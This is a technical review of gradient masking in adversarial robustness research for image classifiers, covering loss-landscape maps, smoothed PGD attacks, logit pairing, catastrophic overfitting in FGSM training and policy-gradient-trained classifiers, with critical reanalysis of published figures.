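The corners of a map can lie outside the attacker's budget. In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) added two sign vectors to an image, with coefficients a and b each ranging from −8/255 to 8/255. When both coefficients are 8/255, the pixel values on which the vectors agree change by 16/255, and the others do not change. Only points with |a| + |b| ≤ 8/255 are within the max-norm budget of 8/255, and these cover half of the map.

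### Measuring curvature and linearity

The curvature of the loss along a unit vector u is roughly

[∇L(x + hu) − ∇L(x)] · u / h

for a small distance h, which takes two backward passes. The choice of h matters. The logits of a ReLU network are exactly linear within each region, so a very small h can miss bends that a full-sized step would cross. The softmax also affects the result. If it is saturated, the loss has almost no gradient and almost no curvature, so the surface looks perfectly flat. Measuring the logits instead avoids this.

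Local linearity compares the true function with its linear prediction over the whole budget. Let f_i be the true class's lead over class i, g_i the gradient of that lead, and γ_i the largest error of the linear prediction anywhere within a max-norm budget ε. Then every permitted perturbation leaves a lead of at least

f_i − ε‖g_i‖₁ − γ_i

and a single step against the sign of g_i leaves at most f_i − ε‖g_i‖₁ + γ_i. If the first expression is positive for every wrong class, no adversarial example exists within the budget. If the second is negative for any class, one step is enough.

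When γ_i is small, the gradient therefore predicts the outcome well, but the outcome depends mostly on f_i and ‖g_i‖₁. For example, the logistic regression model of Goodfellow and colleagues was linear and still easy to fool. Computing γ_i exactly is also hard, because it requires searching all perturbations within the budget for the worst error, just as an attacker searches them for a misclassification.

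### Sharp bends close to the image

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) examined Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, after adversarial training on both clean images and adversarial examples made with a single gradient step towards the class to which the model gave the lowest probability. On 1,000 random test images, they measured the loss after one such step as a percentage of the loss after an iterated attack. It was 19% for a normally trained Inception v3 and 7% for the adversarially trained one. (They describe the first figure as "within 19% of the optimum loss", but the fall to 7% would then mean that the single-step attack came closer to the optimum after adversarial training.) The average cosine between the single-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

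Vanishing gradients cannot explain this, because adversarial training raised the average gradient norm from 0.10 to 0.17. A map of the loss around an image showed the cause more directly. One axis was the sign of the model's own gradient, and the other was an orthogonal direction taken from another Inception model whose adversarial examples also fooled this one. The loss curved sharply very close to the image, so the gradient there poorly predicted the shape of the surface further away.

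Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, found a similar pattern on several CIFAR-10 networks that resisted single-step attacks but not stronger ones. Along the gradient direction, the loss rose steeply next to the image and then quickly fell. *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training* (2020) shows that the curvature of a network's loss surface jumped suddenly during FGSM training, at the moment its accuracy under PGD collapsed.

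Tramèr and colleagues got past the bend by taking a small random step before computing the gradient. The review *Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives their attack as

x_rand = x + α · sign(n), with n drawn from a Gaussian

x′ = x_rand + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(x_rand))

On a linear surface, the random step would gain nothing on average, so with α = ε/2 the attack would achieve only half of FGSM's expected increase in loss. Yet Tramèr and colleagues report that the attack significantly outperformed FGSM at the same budget, on models with and without adversarial training. They attribute this to the gradient being better a short distance from the image than at the image itself.

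The perturbation is also shorter, which may explain part of the improvement. With α = ε/2, each pixel value either changes by ε or returns to its original level. If the random signs agree with the gradient signs on half of the pixels, the perturbation's Euclidean length is 71% of FGSM's. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proves that a random first step shortens the expected perturbation in a related version of FGSM used for training, and argues that the step helps because linear predictions are more accurate over shorter distances. Running plain FGSM with a budget of 0.71ε would help separate the two explanations.

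### Bumpy surfaces under adversarial logit pairing

Harini Kannan and colleagues proposed adversarial logit pairing as a defence for ImageNet classifiers. It adds a penalty to the training loss for differences between the network's logits for an image and for an adversarial version of it. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), they claimed the best accuracy yet under white-box attack. They reported 27.9% accuracy against targeted attacks with a max-norm budget of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training.

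*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) tested the model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 significantly reduced its accuracy. When the attack ran for up to 1,000 steps, the model classified only 0.6% of the images correctly and assigned 98.6% to the attack's target class. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

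Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but said that their published figures came from different, unreleased models. The 27.9% and 0.6% figures therefore come from models with different weights. This does not affect the drop between 20 and 100 steps, because both attacks used the released model.

Engstrom and colleagues mapped the loss along the sign of the gradient and a vector of random signs. On some images, the loss close to the image was lower and bumpier than on a normally trained network. The bumps slowed the attack, which usually needed more steps to succeed, but they did not remove the adversarial examples. At a perturbation size of 16/255, the accuracy of both networks fell to about 0%.

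*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion about two methods that need less computation. Clean logit pairing encourages similar logits for pairs of unperturbed images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Both distorted the loss surface without making the network robust, while adversarial logit pairing added a little robustness beyond that of adversarial training alone. Because logit squeezing works against saturation, its failure shows that a network with small logits can still have gradients that mislead an attack.

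### Averaging over nearby points

A loss surface can have a clear overall slope even though the gradient at a single point is a poor guide to it. Suppose the loss depends on the change δ in one pixel as δ + 0.004 sin(1000δ). As δ goes from 0 to 8/255, the first term rises by 0.031, while the second stays between −0.004 and 0.004. But the slope is 1 + 4 cos(1000δ), which swings between −3 and 5 and has the right sign at only 58% of points. If the attacker averages the gradient over 16 nearby points, chosen by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005, the average has the right sign about 92% of the time.

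Eustratiadis and colleagues built this averaging into PGD. At each step, their attack makes 16 noisy copies of the current image, averages the loss gradients at those copies, and moves each pixel according to the sign of the average. This approximates the gradient of a blurred loss surface. With too little noise, the copies all lie on the same ripple in the surface, and with too much, they differ too much from the image to be informative about the surface near it.

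The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 8/255, for six defences with rough loss surfaces. PNI, L2P, SE-SNN and WCA add random noise inside the network, k-WTA replaces the ReLU with a discontinuous function, and AA puts an extra layer in front of the network that makes the loss discontinuous.

| Defence | PGD, 100 steps | Smoothed PGD, 10 steps | Smoothed PGD, 100 steps |
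|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | 31.4% | 34.8% | 13.7% |
| L2P | 20.5% | 47.2% | 18.2% |
| SE-SNN | 13.9% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| WCA | 58.6% | 53.3% | 37.6% |
| AA | 43.6% | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| k-WTA | 48.2% | 33.1% | 30.7% |

Smoothing lowered the accuracy of every defence at 100 steps, but it also required 16 times as many gradients. Ten smoothed steps use more gradients than 100 ordinary ones, yet they were clearly stronger only against WCA and k-WTA, and were far weaker against L2P. Eustratiadis and colleagues do not report a run of ordinary PGD with 1,600 steps, which would show how much of the improvement comes from smoothing rather than extra computation.

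Noise inside the network causes a separate problem, because the gradient then varies even at a fixed point. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many random draws of the network's noise. Against PNI, ten steps of PGD with neither kind of averaging left an accuracy of 50.6%. Averaging over the network's noise lowered it to 49.1% and averaging over nearby points to 48.7%, but doing both lowered it to 34.8%. Increasing either number of samples to 32 did not make up for leaving out the other. (Randomness also masked the gradients of Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a 2024 defence.)

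### Whether flattening the surface makes a network robust

Adversarial training with a strong attack makes the loss surface less curved, the opposite of what single-step training does. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) maps the loss along a direction perpendicular to the decision boundary and a random direction. Before adversarial training, the surface curved strongly in some directions, and afterwards it was almost linear. Simple attacks therefore work nearly as well as complicated ones on these networks, whereas on ordinary networks 20 steps of PGD are much more effective than FGSM.

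This suggests training for flatness directly. CURE, the method proposed in the same paper, penalises the change in the gradient over a short step in the direction of the gradient's sign. Local linearity regularisation, which Chongli Qin and colleagues proposed in 2019, searches within the perturbation budget for the point where the linear prediction of the loss is worst and penalises the error there. It also penalises the change in loss that the gradient predicts at that point. This second penalty is necessary as well, because a linear surface can still be steep.

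Gomes independently tested CURE alongside networks trained in other ways. The last two columns give the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations, and the average error of a linear approximation to the predicted class's logit, as a multiple of the logit's size. All attacks used a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | AutoAttack | Cosine | Linear error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
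| Ordinary | 97.5% | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.06 | 3.85 |
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 27.5% | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| CURE | 77.5% | 40.5% | 33.5% | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 63.5% | 18.5% | 10.0% | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| FGSM, ε = 16/255 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 | 11.28 |

CURE's robustness was largely real, since AutoAttack lowered its accuracy by only seven points more than FGSM did. CURE scored six points higher than the PGD-trained network in the table, but this difference could be due to chance, because all the accuracies are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests a test set of only 200 images. The other published models in the same tests classified between 39.0% and 61.5% of the images correctly under AutoAttack, although some used larger networks or extra data.

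A flat loss surface is not enough to make a network robust. The network with Jacobian regularisation, which penalises the sensitivity of the logits to the input, had clean accuracy, cosine and linear error close to those of the PGD-trained network, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 10.0%. The gradient predicted the effect of a perturbation about equally well on both networks, but perturbations caused misclassification more often on the Jacobian-regularised network.

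Gomes recommends the cosine between FGSM and PGD perturbations as a measure of gradient masking that takes little compute. However, the ordinary network had almost the same cosine as the FGSM-trained one, and 25 steps of PGD reduced the accuracy of both to 0%. A low cosine shows that the gradient changes direction, but an iterated attack can often follow those changes. The linear error has a different weakness. It divides by a logit, so a logit close to zero can produce a huge value that dominates the average.

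### Restarts that agree with each other

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starts on images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and plotted 20 runs for each image. The runs ended at many different points, often far apart within the perturbation budget, but with very similar losses, especially on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues took this as evidence that no other gradient-based method would do much better.

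Twenty runs of the attack have a 95% chance of finding a better maximum only if at least 14% of the starting points lead to it. If 1% do, the chance is 18%. The runs also share a loss function, so all of them can fail in the same way if that loss points the attack towards the wrong class.

In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with untargeted PGD on the logit margin. With 200 steps and 20 restarts, this left a robust accuracy of 61.10%. They then ran a separate attack against each wrong class, with the same number of steps and restarts. This multi-targeted attack reduced accuracy to 56.30%.

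Extra computation does not explain the difference. The untargeted attack used 4,000 steps per image and the multi-targeted attack used 36,000. But when Uesato and colleagues ran the untargeted attack for 100,000 steps (1,000 restarts of 100 steps each), it was slightly weaker than with 4,000.

The maps cover four images on which the untargeted attack failed and the multi-targeted attack succeeded. One axis is the worst perturbation that PGD found, and the other is a random direction. The surfaces were rather smooth, and over a large part of the permitted region the slope led PGD to the same side of the map. Uesato and colleagues regard the smoothness as weak evidence against gradient masking. It is certainly evidence against bumps like those that Engstrom and colleagues saw, but the gradient of the untargeted loss still did not lead to the adversarial examples that all four images had.

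An attack can fail in this way even if every logit is linear. Suppose one pixel can change by δ between −1 and 1, and the true class's logit exceeds class A's by 1 − 0.8δ and class B's by 1.5 + 1.8δ. At δ = 0, class A is the runner-up, so an attack on the logit margin increases δ. It stops at δ = 1, where the true class still leads class A by 0.2. An attack that targets class B decreases δ instead and succeeds, because at δ = −1 class B's logit is 0.3 higher than the true class's.

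In this one-pixel example, 40% of random starts lie on the side where B is the runner-up. Random starts help much less in a real image. If all the components of a lead's gradient have the same size, a uniformly random start in 3,072 dimensions typically changes the lead by about 1/96 as much as an aligned perturbation could. The runner-up then stays the same unless two classes are almost tied, so nearly every restart moves toward the same class. This would explain why 1,000 restarts did not help, and it may also explain the similar losses that Mądry and colleagues observed.

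### Gradient traps and imbalanced gradients

An attack can fail even if it finds the exact maximum of the cross-entropy loss. Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ran PGD on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and recorded how much the loss rose on each image. On some images where the attack failed, the loss rose as much as on images where it succeeded. In the ten failures with the largest increases, the probability had spread over several wrong classes, none of which dominated. They call these cases gradient traps.

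With ten classes, a prediction with a cross-entropy between 0.69 and 2.30 can be either correct or wrong, so raising the loss within this range may not bring the attacker closer to a misclassification.

An attack that finds the maximum of the cross-entropy can still miss a misclassification. Xia and colleagues show this with a network that has two inputs, a and b, and three classes with logits 0.2a + 0.8b, 0.9a + 0.4b and 0.3a + 0.9b. The original input is (−0.5, 0.4), the first class is the true one, and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.2. Within that range, the cross-entropy is highest at (−0.3, 0.2), where it is 1.007. The three class probabilities there are 36.5%, 27.3% and 36.2%, so the prediction is still correct. At (−0.3, 0.6), the loss is only 0.981, but the network misclassifies the input, giving the third class 38.6% and the first 37.5%.

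To measure the effect on real images, they attacked the CIFAR-10 network with 22 losses, including a targeted cross-entropy and a targeted logit margin for each class. At a max-norm budget of 0.024, ordinary PGD on cross-entropy left accuracy at 62.3%, and adding perturbations from other models lowered it to 61.9%. Accuracy fell to 56.5% when an image counted as robust only if it also withstood all the other losses. The strongest single attack still left accuracy at 60.9%, because different images required different losses or target classes, as in the experiment by Uesato and colleagues.

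The gradient of the logit margin is the difference between the gradients of two logits, and an attack follows it to raise a wrong class's logit and lower the true class's. If one of the two gradients is much larger near the image but soon stops helping, it can send the attack in the wrong direction. Xingjun Ma and colleagues call this problem imbalanced gradients.

For example, let the true class's logit be 0.6 + δ, and let the runner-up's be 5δ for δ between −0.05 and 0.05 and constant outside that range. The runner-up's steeper slope makes the attack increase δ, and the margin between the two logits falls from 0.6 at δ = 0 to 0.4 at δ = 0.05. The margin then rises again, so PGD with small steps stalls. An attacker who ignores the runner-up and only lowers the true class's logit moves to δ = −1, where the runner-up wins by 0.15. The attack proposed by Ma and colleagues uses this idea, first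 following the gradients of the margin's individual terms and then the gradient of the full margin.

### Outside the slice

A map of a CIFAR-10 image covers two of 3,072 dimensions, and the adversarial perturbation may lie almost entirely in the others. On the adversarially trained Inception model, the single-step and multi-step perturbations had an average cosine of 0.02, so a map through the single-step direction and a random one contains only about 0.04% of the multi-step perturbation's squared length. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a second axis that they already knew led to adversarial examples, which a researcher who has not yet found a successful attack cannot do.

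Sharp curvature can disappear from a map drawn along random directions. The average curvature over random directions equals the average of the Hessian's eigenvalues. If the surface has a curvature of 100 in one direction and none in the other 3,071, the average is about 0.03. A smooth map is therefore weaker evidence about the surface than a bumpy one. Eustratiadis and colleagues mapped nine of the highest-scoring defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and the maps were smooth. This rules out visible roughness in those slices, but other slices could still be rough.

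The grid can also hide or distort ripples. The ripple in the one-pixel example repeats every 0.0063, while one brightness step is 0.0039. A map with one point per brightness step would have fewer than two points per ripple and would show a false, slower wave.

A smooth loss curve within one perturbation budget does not predict robustness at a larger one. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compares two networks adversarially trained at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. During 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.1, their average losses rose in almost the same way and ended only 0.052 apart. Their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 differed substantially, but the recorded attacks stayed within 0.1 of the image.

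## Training experiments that make gradients misleading

Training experiments come closer to showing what causes misleading gradients than measurements on a finished network, which can only describe them. In these experiments, the researcher changes part of the training procedure and checks whether attacks start to fail. In the best-studied case, a fairly robust network becomes almost completely vulnerable within a few hundred weight updates, even as it gets better at resisting the attack used in its training.

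### Single-step adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for weights that minimise the loss on the worst permitted version of each training image:

Σ max_δ L(x + δ, y), with δ inside the budget

Nobody can compute this inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses whatever perturbation an attack finds. Training can then lower the loss either by making the network robust or by reshaping its loss surface so that this attack no longer finds the perturbations that would fool the network.

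PGD with seven steps needs seven extra gradient computations per batch, while FGSM needs one. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, compared several versions of FGSM training on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They tested the trained networks with 50-step PGD and ten restarts.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
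| The same, with early stopping | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

In the runs that ended at 0.00%, the network was reasonably robust at first. Its accuracy under PGD then fell to zero within a couple of epochs, even on the training images, while it learned to classify the FGSM images well. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. They could detect it by attacking one training batch with five steps of PGD after each epoch, and stopping early preserved some of the robustness.

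FGSM training can also produce real robustness. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues used an exact solver to verify small networks at a budget of 0.1. The solver confirmed a robust accuracy of 96.8% for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one.

### Correct at the full step, wrong at a smaller one

Hoki Kim, Woojin Lee and Jaewook Lee described in 2021 how, after the collapse, the network can classify an image correctly after the full FGSM step but incorrectly after a smaller step in the same direction.

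In a made-up example, a two-class network has a logit margin of 2 − 1.5t + 0.25t², where t is the step size in brightness levels, with a budget of 8.

| Step t | Logit margin | Confidence in the true class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 88% | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 68% | 0.387 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 44% | 0.826 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 68% | 0.387 |
| 8 | 6.00 | 99.8% | 0.002 |

The network misclassifies every image between t = 2 and t = 4. FGSM jumps to t = 8, where the network is more confident in the right answer than on the clean image. PGD with steps of one brightness level stops at t = 3 and succeeds.

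FGSM training hardly corrects this error. The size of a weight update from one image is proportional to 1 − p_y, which is 0.0025 at t = 8 and 0.56 at t = 3. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin is more than 200 times as large for the misclassified image at t = 3, but FGSM never produces that image.

The loss at t = 8 is also lower than the loss on the clean image, even though the attack was supposed to raise it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a thesis, calls such images abnormal adversarial examples. A few of them appear before the collapse, which suggests the distortion starts on some images while the network as a whole still looks robust.

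Wong and colleagues found signs of the same distortion in real networks. PGD changed most pixel values by close to the 8/255 limit on a healthy network, but on a collapsed network more of the changes fell between zero and the limit. They suggest that starting FGSM from the clean image causes this, because FGSM then changes each pixel value by either zero or the full limit and never trains the network on intermediate changes.

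This would explain why a random start helps with a step of 8/255 but not with one of 16/255. From any starting point, the longer step reaches or passes the limit, so after projection every change is again exactly 8/255. With the shorter step, about half of the pixel values reach the limit and the rest are spread evenly between their original value and the limit. The perturbation still has 82% of the full step's Euclidean length, so a random start adds variety without training the network on images as close as t = 3, and it may not protect reliably.

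### The collapse, batch by batch

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM from the clean image. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. The following measurements come from two consecutive checkpoints.

| Measurement | Before | After |
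|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's | 0.82 | 0.00 |

In a finer series, the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and accuracy under PGD dropped only after that. The training attack started to point the wrong way before the network lost its robustness, as we would expect if the misleading gradient caused that drop in robustness.

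After the collapse, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, although ten steps broke the network. Each of the three steps was 2/255, so if the attack started at the clean image, it changed no pixel value by more than 6/255, which is well inside the budget. An attacker therefore probably could not succeed on this network just by shortening the FGSM step, and needed to change direction several times.

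Pan suggests that changes in the last layer's weights could contribute by saturating the softmax, but the training setup makes severe saturation unlikely. Pan used label smoothing of 0.4, which with ten classes sets a target probability of 64% for the true class and 4% for each of the others. With these targets, the loss is lowest at a logit margin of ln 16, or about 2.8, whereas softmax rounding only becomes a concern near a margin of 10. Shortly before the collapse, the median margin was 1.02 for the images that lost their robustness early and 1.62 for the others.

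Pan attributes the collapse mainly to the weights drifting in a direction that barely affects the training loss. When Pan moved the weights in a straight line from their running average to the collapsed network, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its original value. Minimising the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back.

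This is a better explanation of why the network stays collapsed than of why it collapses. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three of Pan's runs, so a steady bias toward collapse seems more likely than random drift. Pan accepts that plain FGSM training has this bias and that, because of it, resetting the weights to their running average cannot stop the collapse.

The running average stayed robust through the event, as expected, because 100 batches replace only about 5% of it. Its later behaviour is better evidence. In a public benchmark, 11 CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. The average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the weights in four of these runs and did not collapse within the 100 epochs of training in the other seven.

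*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers another explanation, which it calls trigger overfitting. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern to some training images so that the network learns to associate the pattern with a class. An FGSM perturbation could work the same way because it depends on the true label. The network may learn to recognise the label from the perturbation instead of the image.

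The network that Gomes trained with FGSM at 16/255 fits this explanation. It classified more FGSM images correctly than clean ones, so the perturbation seems to have made the images easier to classify, although the difference was probably only about 12 images. Further evidence comes from Guillermo Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, who induced the collapse by changing the training data. A complete explanation therefore has to include what the images contain as well as how the attack and the optimiser work.

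### Interventions that prevent the collapse

If misaligned gradients cause the collapse, then keeping them aligned should prevent it. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* tests this with GradAlign, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · [1 − cos(∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y))]

Here η is a random perturbation inside the budget and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which is zero when the gradient points the same way at both points. The penalty prevented the collapse over five runs per setting without early stopping, including at larger budgets, and clean accuracy matched ten-step PGD training. Training took about three times as long as with FGSM because updating the weights requires differentiating the input gradient.

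This is good evidence that misalignment matters, but the penalty may also work in other ways. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) first simplified GradAlign by aligning the logits instead of the gradients, which halved the training time and gave better results. They then removed the alignment altogether, kept only the random noise on the images, and reported that this was also effective. An explicit alignment term is therefore unnecessary, although the noise may itself make the gradients more consistent.

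Later methods include N-FGSM, which starts from noise that can exceed the budget, and ZeroGrad, which discards the smallest gradient components. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) compares many such methods, and *SORA* (2026) groups existing remedies by strategy, such as adding randomness, adding a penalty or adapting the attack's step size. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with standard deviations over training runs. Pan co-wrote the benchmark and took all the results from it except those for his own method.

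| Training method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 14.87 ± 3.77% |
| FGSM from a random start | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 16.33 ± 0.67% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 18.79 ± 0.08% |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 17.87 ± 0.19% |
| ELLE (penalises local nonlinearity) | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 18.81 ± 0.21% |
| N-AAER (penalises abnormal examples) | 47.38 ± 0.18% | 8.74 ± 11.65% |
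| Pan's method | 50.45 ± 0.20% | 20.47 ± 0.11% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 19.77 ± 0.16% |

The benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD, so plain FGSM training scores far above zero even though it collapses later. The standard deviations show which remedies are unreliable. If ELLE had three runs, its mean and standard deviation on CIFAR-10 fit two runs at about 47% accuracy and one at about 3%. Under the benchmark's other attack suite, the same calculation puts the collapsed run at about 25%, so the drop in accuracy would have looked about half as large. The abnormal-example penalty worked on CIFAR-10, but at least one of its Tiny-ImageNet runs must have ended with accuracy close to zero.

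Pan's method adds a safeguard to a training loss that keeps the logits on clean and attacked images close together. After each epoch, it checks accuracy under PGD on validation images. If this accuracy has fallen more than eight points below its best value, the method resets the weights to their running average. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed to an AutoAttack accuracy of about 7.5% without the safeguard, while all four finished above 50% with it.

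The reset changes neither the attack nor the loss, so a network can avoid the collapse without an explicit correction to its gradients. However, the reset only works if the running average is still robust. The evidence is also limited, since Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

The two collapsed runs had clean accuracies above 92%. Their accuracy under 50 steps of PGD was about 25%, more than three times their accuracy under AutoAttack. Running PGD for longer than the training check did would have revealed the collapse, but not its full extent.

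### Classifiers trained by policy gradient

Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, changed the training objective instead of the attack. Ordinary supervised training gives the network the correct label. In their policy-gradient training, the network samples a class from its own probabilities and receives a reward of 1 if the class is correct and 0 otherwise. The update makes rewarded choices more likely. Half of the time, the network instead chooses the class uniformly at random, to encourage exploration.

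The table shows the accuracy of a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The last two columns are for networks that also received adversarial training.

| Attack | Supervised | Policy gradient | Supervised, adversarial | Policy gradient, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.74% | 88.50% | 90.11% | 87.63% |
| PGD, L2 budget 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% | 4.96% | 48.63% |
| Transfer from the supervised network | 5.81% | 8.29% | 9.53% | 30.88% |
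| PGD, max-norm 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% | 25.08% | 38.49% |
| PGD, max-norm 16/255 | 0.29% | 4.18% | 1.44% | 8.49% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% | 24.87% | 36.27% |
| Square Attack | 11.60% | 11.96% | 19.55% | 32.41% |

The attacks in the table did not all have the same budget, so the 55.77% may be a smaller gain over supervised training than it appears. PGD and the transfer attack used an L2 budget of 7.0, enough to change every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 32 brightness steps. Zou and colleagues also give 7.0 as the AutoAttack budget but do not name its norm, and they describe Square Attack as a max-norm attack.

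AutoAttack seems to have used a max-norm budget of about 7/255. If it had used an L2 budget of 7.0, Auto-PGD would have been much weaker than ordinary PGD on the supervised network, leaving 15.42% accuracy instead of 5.00%. A max-norm budget of 7.0 would allow any image, since pixel values run from 0 to 1. But 15.42% is close to the 13.35% that PGD left at 8/255. The drop from 55.77% to 16.71% therefore probably reflects a change of norm as well as a stronger attack.

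The adversarially trained supervised network has a clean accuracy of 90.11% in the PGD results and 87.03% in the AutoAttack results, so the two sets of results may come from different training runs.

The 11.96% and 11.60% reported for Square Attack are probably the accuracies after all four AutoAttack attacks, not after Square Attack alone. AutoAttack normally runs each attack only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous ones. This would explain why, in all 12 AutoAttack results that Zou and colleagues report, accuracy never rises from one attack to the next and the accuracy for FAB exactly equals that for targeted Auto-PGD.

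Even so, the max-norm results are enough to reject the apparent L2 robustness. A max-norm perturbation of 16/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of at most 3.5, which is within the L2 budget of 7.0. PGD with that max-norm budget reduced the policy-gradient network's accuracy to 4.18%. If the tests used the same weights, the network's true robust accuracy at the L2 budget is at most 4.18%, rather than the apparent 55.77%.

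The transfer results, obtained with a matching budget, support the same conclusion. Perturbations that fooled the supervised network left the policy-gradient network with 8.29% accuracy, while perturbations computed on the policy-gradient network itself left it with 48.84%. The latter also left the supervised network with 48.45% accuracy, even though that network was easy to fool, so the attack on the policy-gradient network had failed to find good perturbations.

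### Why the L2 attack failed

Zou and colleagues recorded the gradients during the L2 attack. On the supervised network, the cosine between successive gradients was about 0.8 and the gradient's length about 0.6. On the policy-gradient network, the cosine was about −0.2 and the length about 0.1. They argue that unstable directions and small gradients together stop the attack from making progress.

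The gradient's small length is not a convincing cause by itself. L2 PGD divides the gradient by its length, so it moves by 0.3 per step whether the gradient is large or small. A small gradient means the loss changes slowly, but an attack can still make progress if the direction is right. On clean images, the average gradient length was also only about 10% lower than on the supervised network (1.95 compared with 2.16).

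The unstable direction is a better explanation. Suppose the cosine between steps k apart is the cosine between successive steps raised to the power k. With a successive cosine of 0.8, 250 steps of 0.3 would take the attack about 14 from the start if nothing limited it, which is twice the budget. With a cosine of −0.2, it would end up only about 3.9 away, because many steps would partly cancel earlier ones. That is still further than the max-norm attack needed to go, so the L2 attack must have been moving in poor directions as well as covering less distance.

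Zou and colleagues connect these measurements to the attack with a theorem that limits how much the loss can rise, based on the gradient lengths, and how much the margin can fall, based on the distance travelled. But a limit for one attack path does not protect a network against better paths, and the max-norm results show that better paths existed.

Saturation probably doesn't explain a failed L2 attack on the policy-gradient network, although tiny gradients can shrink that attack's steps while sign steps keep their full size. Zou and colleagues measured predictive entropy, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when the probabilities are spread out, and found it consistently higher for the policy-gradient network than for either supervised network. Raina and colleagues found the opposite, accidental overconfidence, in an adversarially trained text classifier.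 Auto-PGD with cross-entropy also did nearly as well on the policy-gradient network as the full AutoAttack bundle, which would be surprising if the network's gradients had vanished.

Average entropy could still hide a group of very confident images. Plotting each image's logit margin, or repeating the L2 attack with a logit-margin loss, would show whether it does.

### What policy-gradient training changed

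Zou and colleagues attribute the unstable gradients to randomness in the training signal, and say that different sampled classes give different gradient directions for the same image. But under their stated objective, a wrong class earns no reward and therefore produces no update. A correct class produces the ordinary cross-entropy update. With ten classes and random choices half of the time, the network samples the correct class with probability

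0.05 + 0.5 p_y

Policy-gradient training is therefore, on average, cross-entropy training with a weight on each image. The weight is 0.10 when the network's confidence in the true class is 10%, and about 0.55 when it is 99%. Compared with supervised training, the network learns less from the hardest images and randomly skips about half of the easy ones each time.

The policy-gradient network also trained for 2,000 epochs, while the supervised one trained for 100. Even if it skipped half of the images, the policy-gradient network made about ten times as many passes over the data. Supervised training also lowered its learning rate tenfold for the last 20 epochs, while Zou and colleagues give a single rate for policy-gradient training. Any of these differences might have changed the gradients. A supervised network trained for 1,000 epochs with randomly skipped images would be a better comparison.

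The L2 attack looks even less reliable on larger networks. It left an ordinary supervised ResNet-18 with 46.08% accuracy, or 67.61% if the network had been pretrained. Zou and colleagues attribute this to smoother representations in deeper networks, but the attack probably failed on the supervised ResNet too. Gomes's ordinary network had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack at a max-norm budget of 8/255, which allows perturbations with a Euclidean length of at most 1.74.

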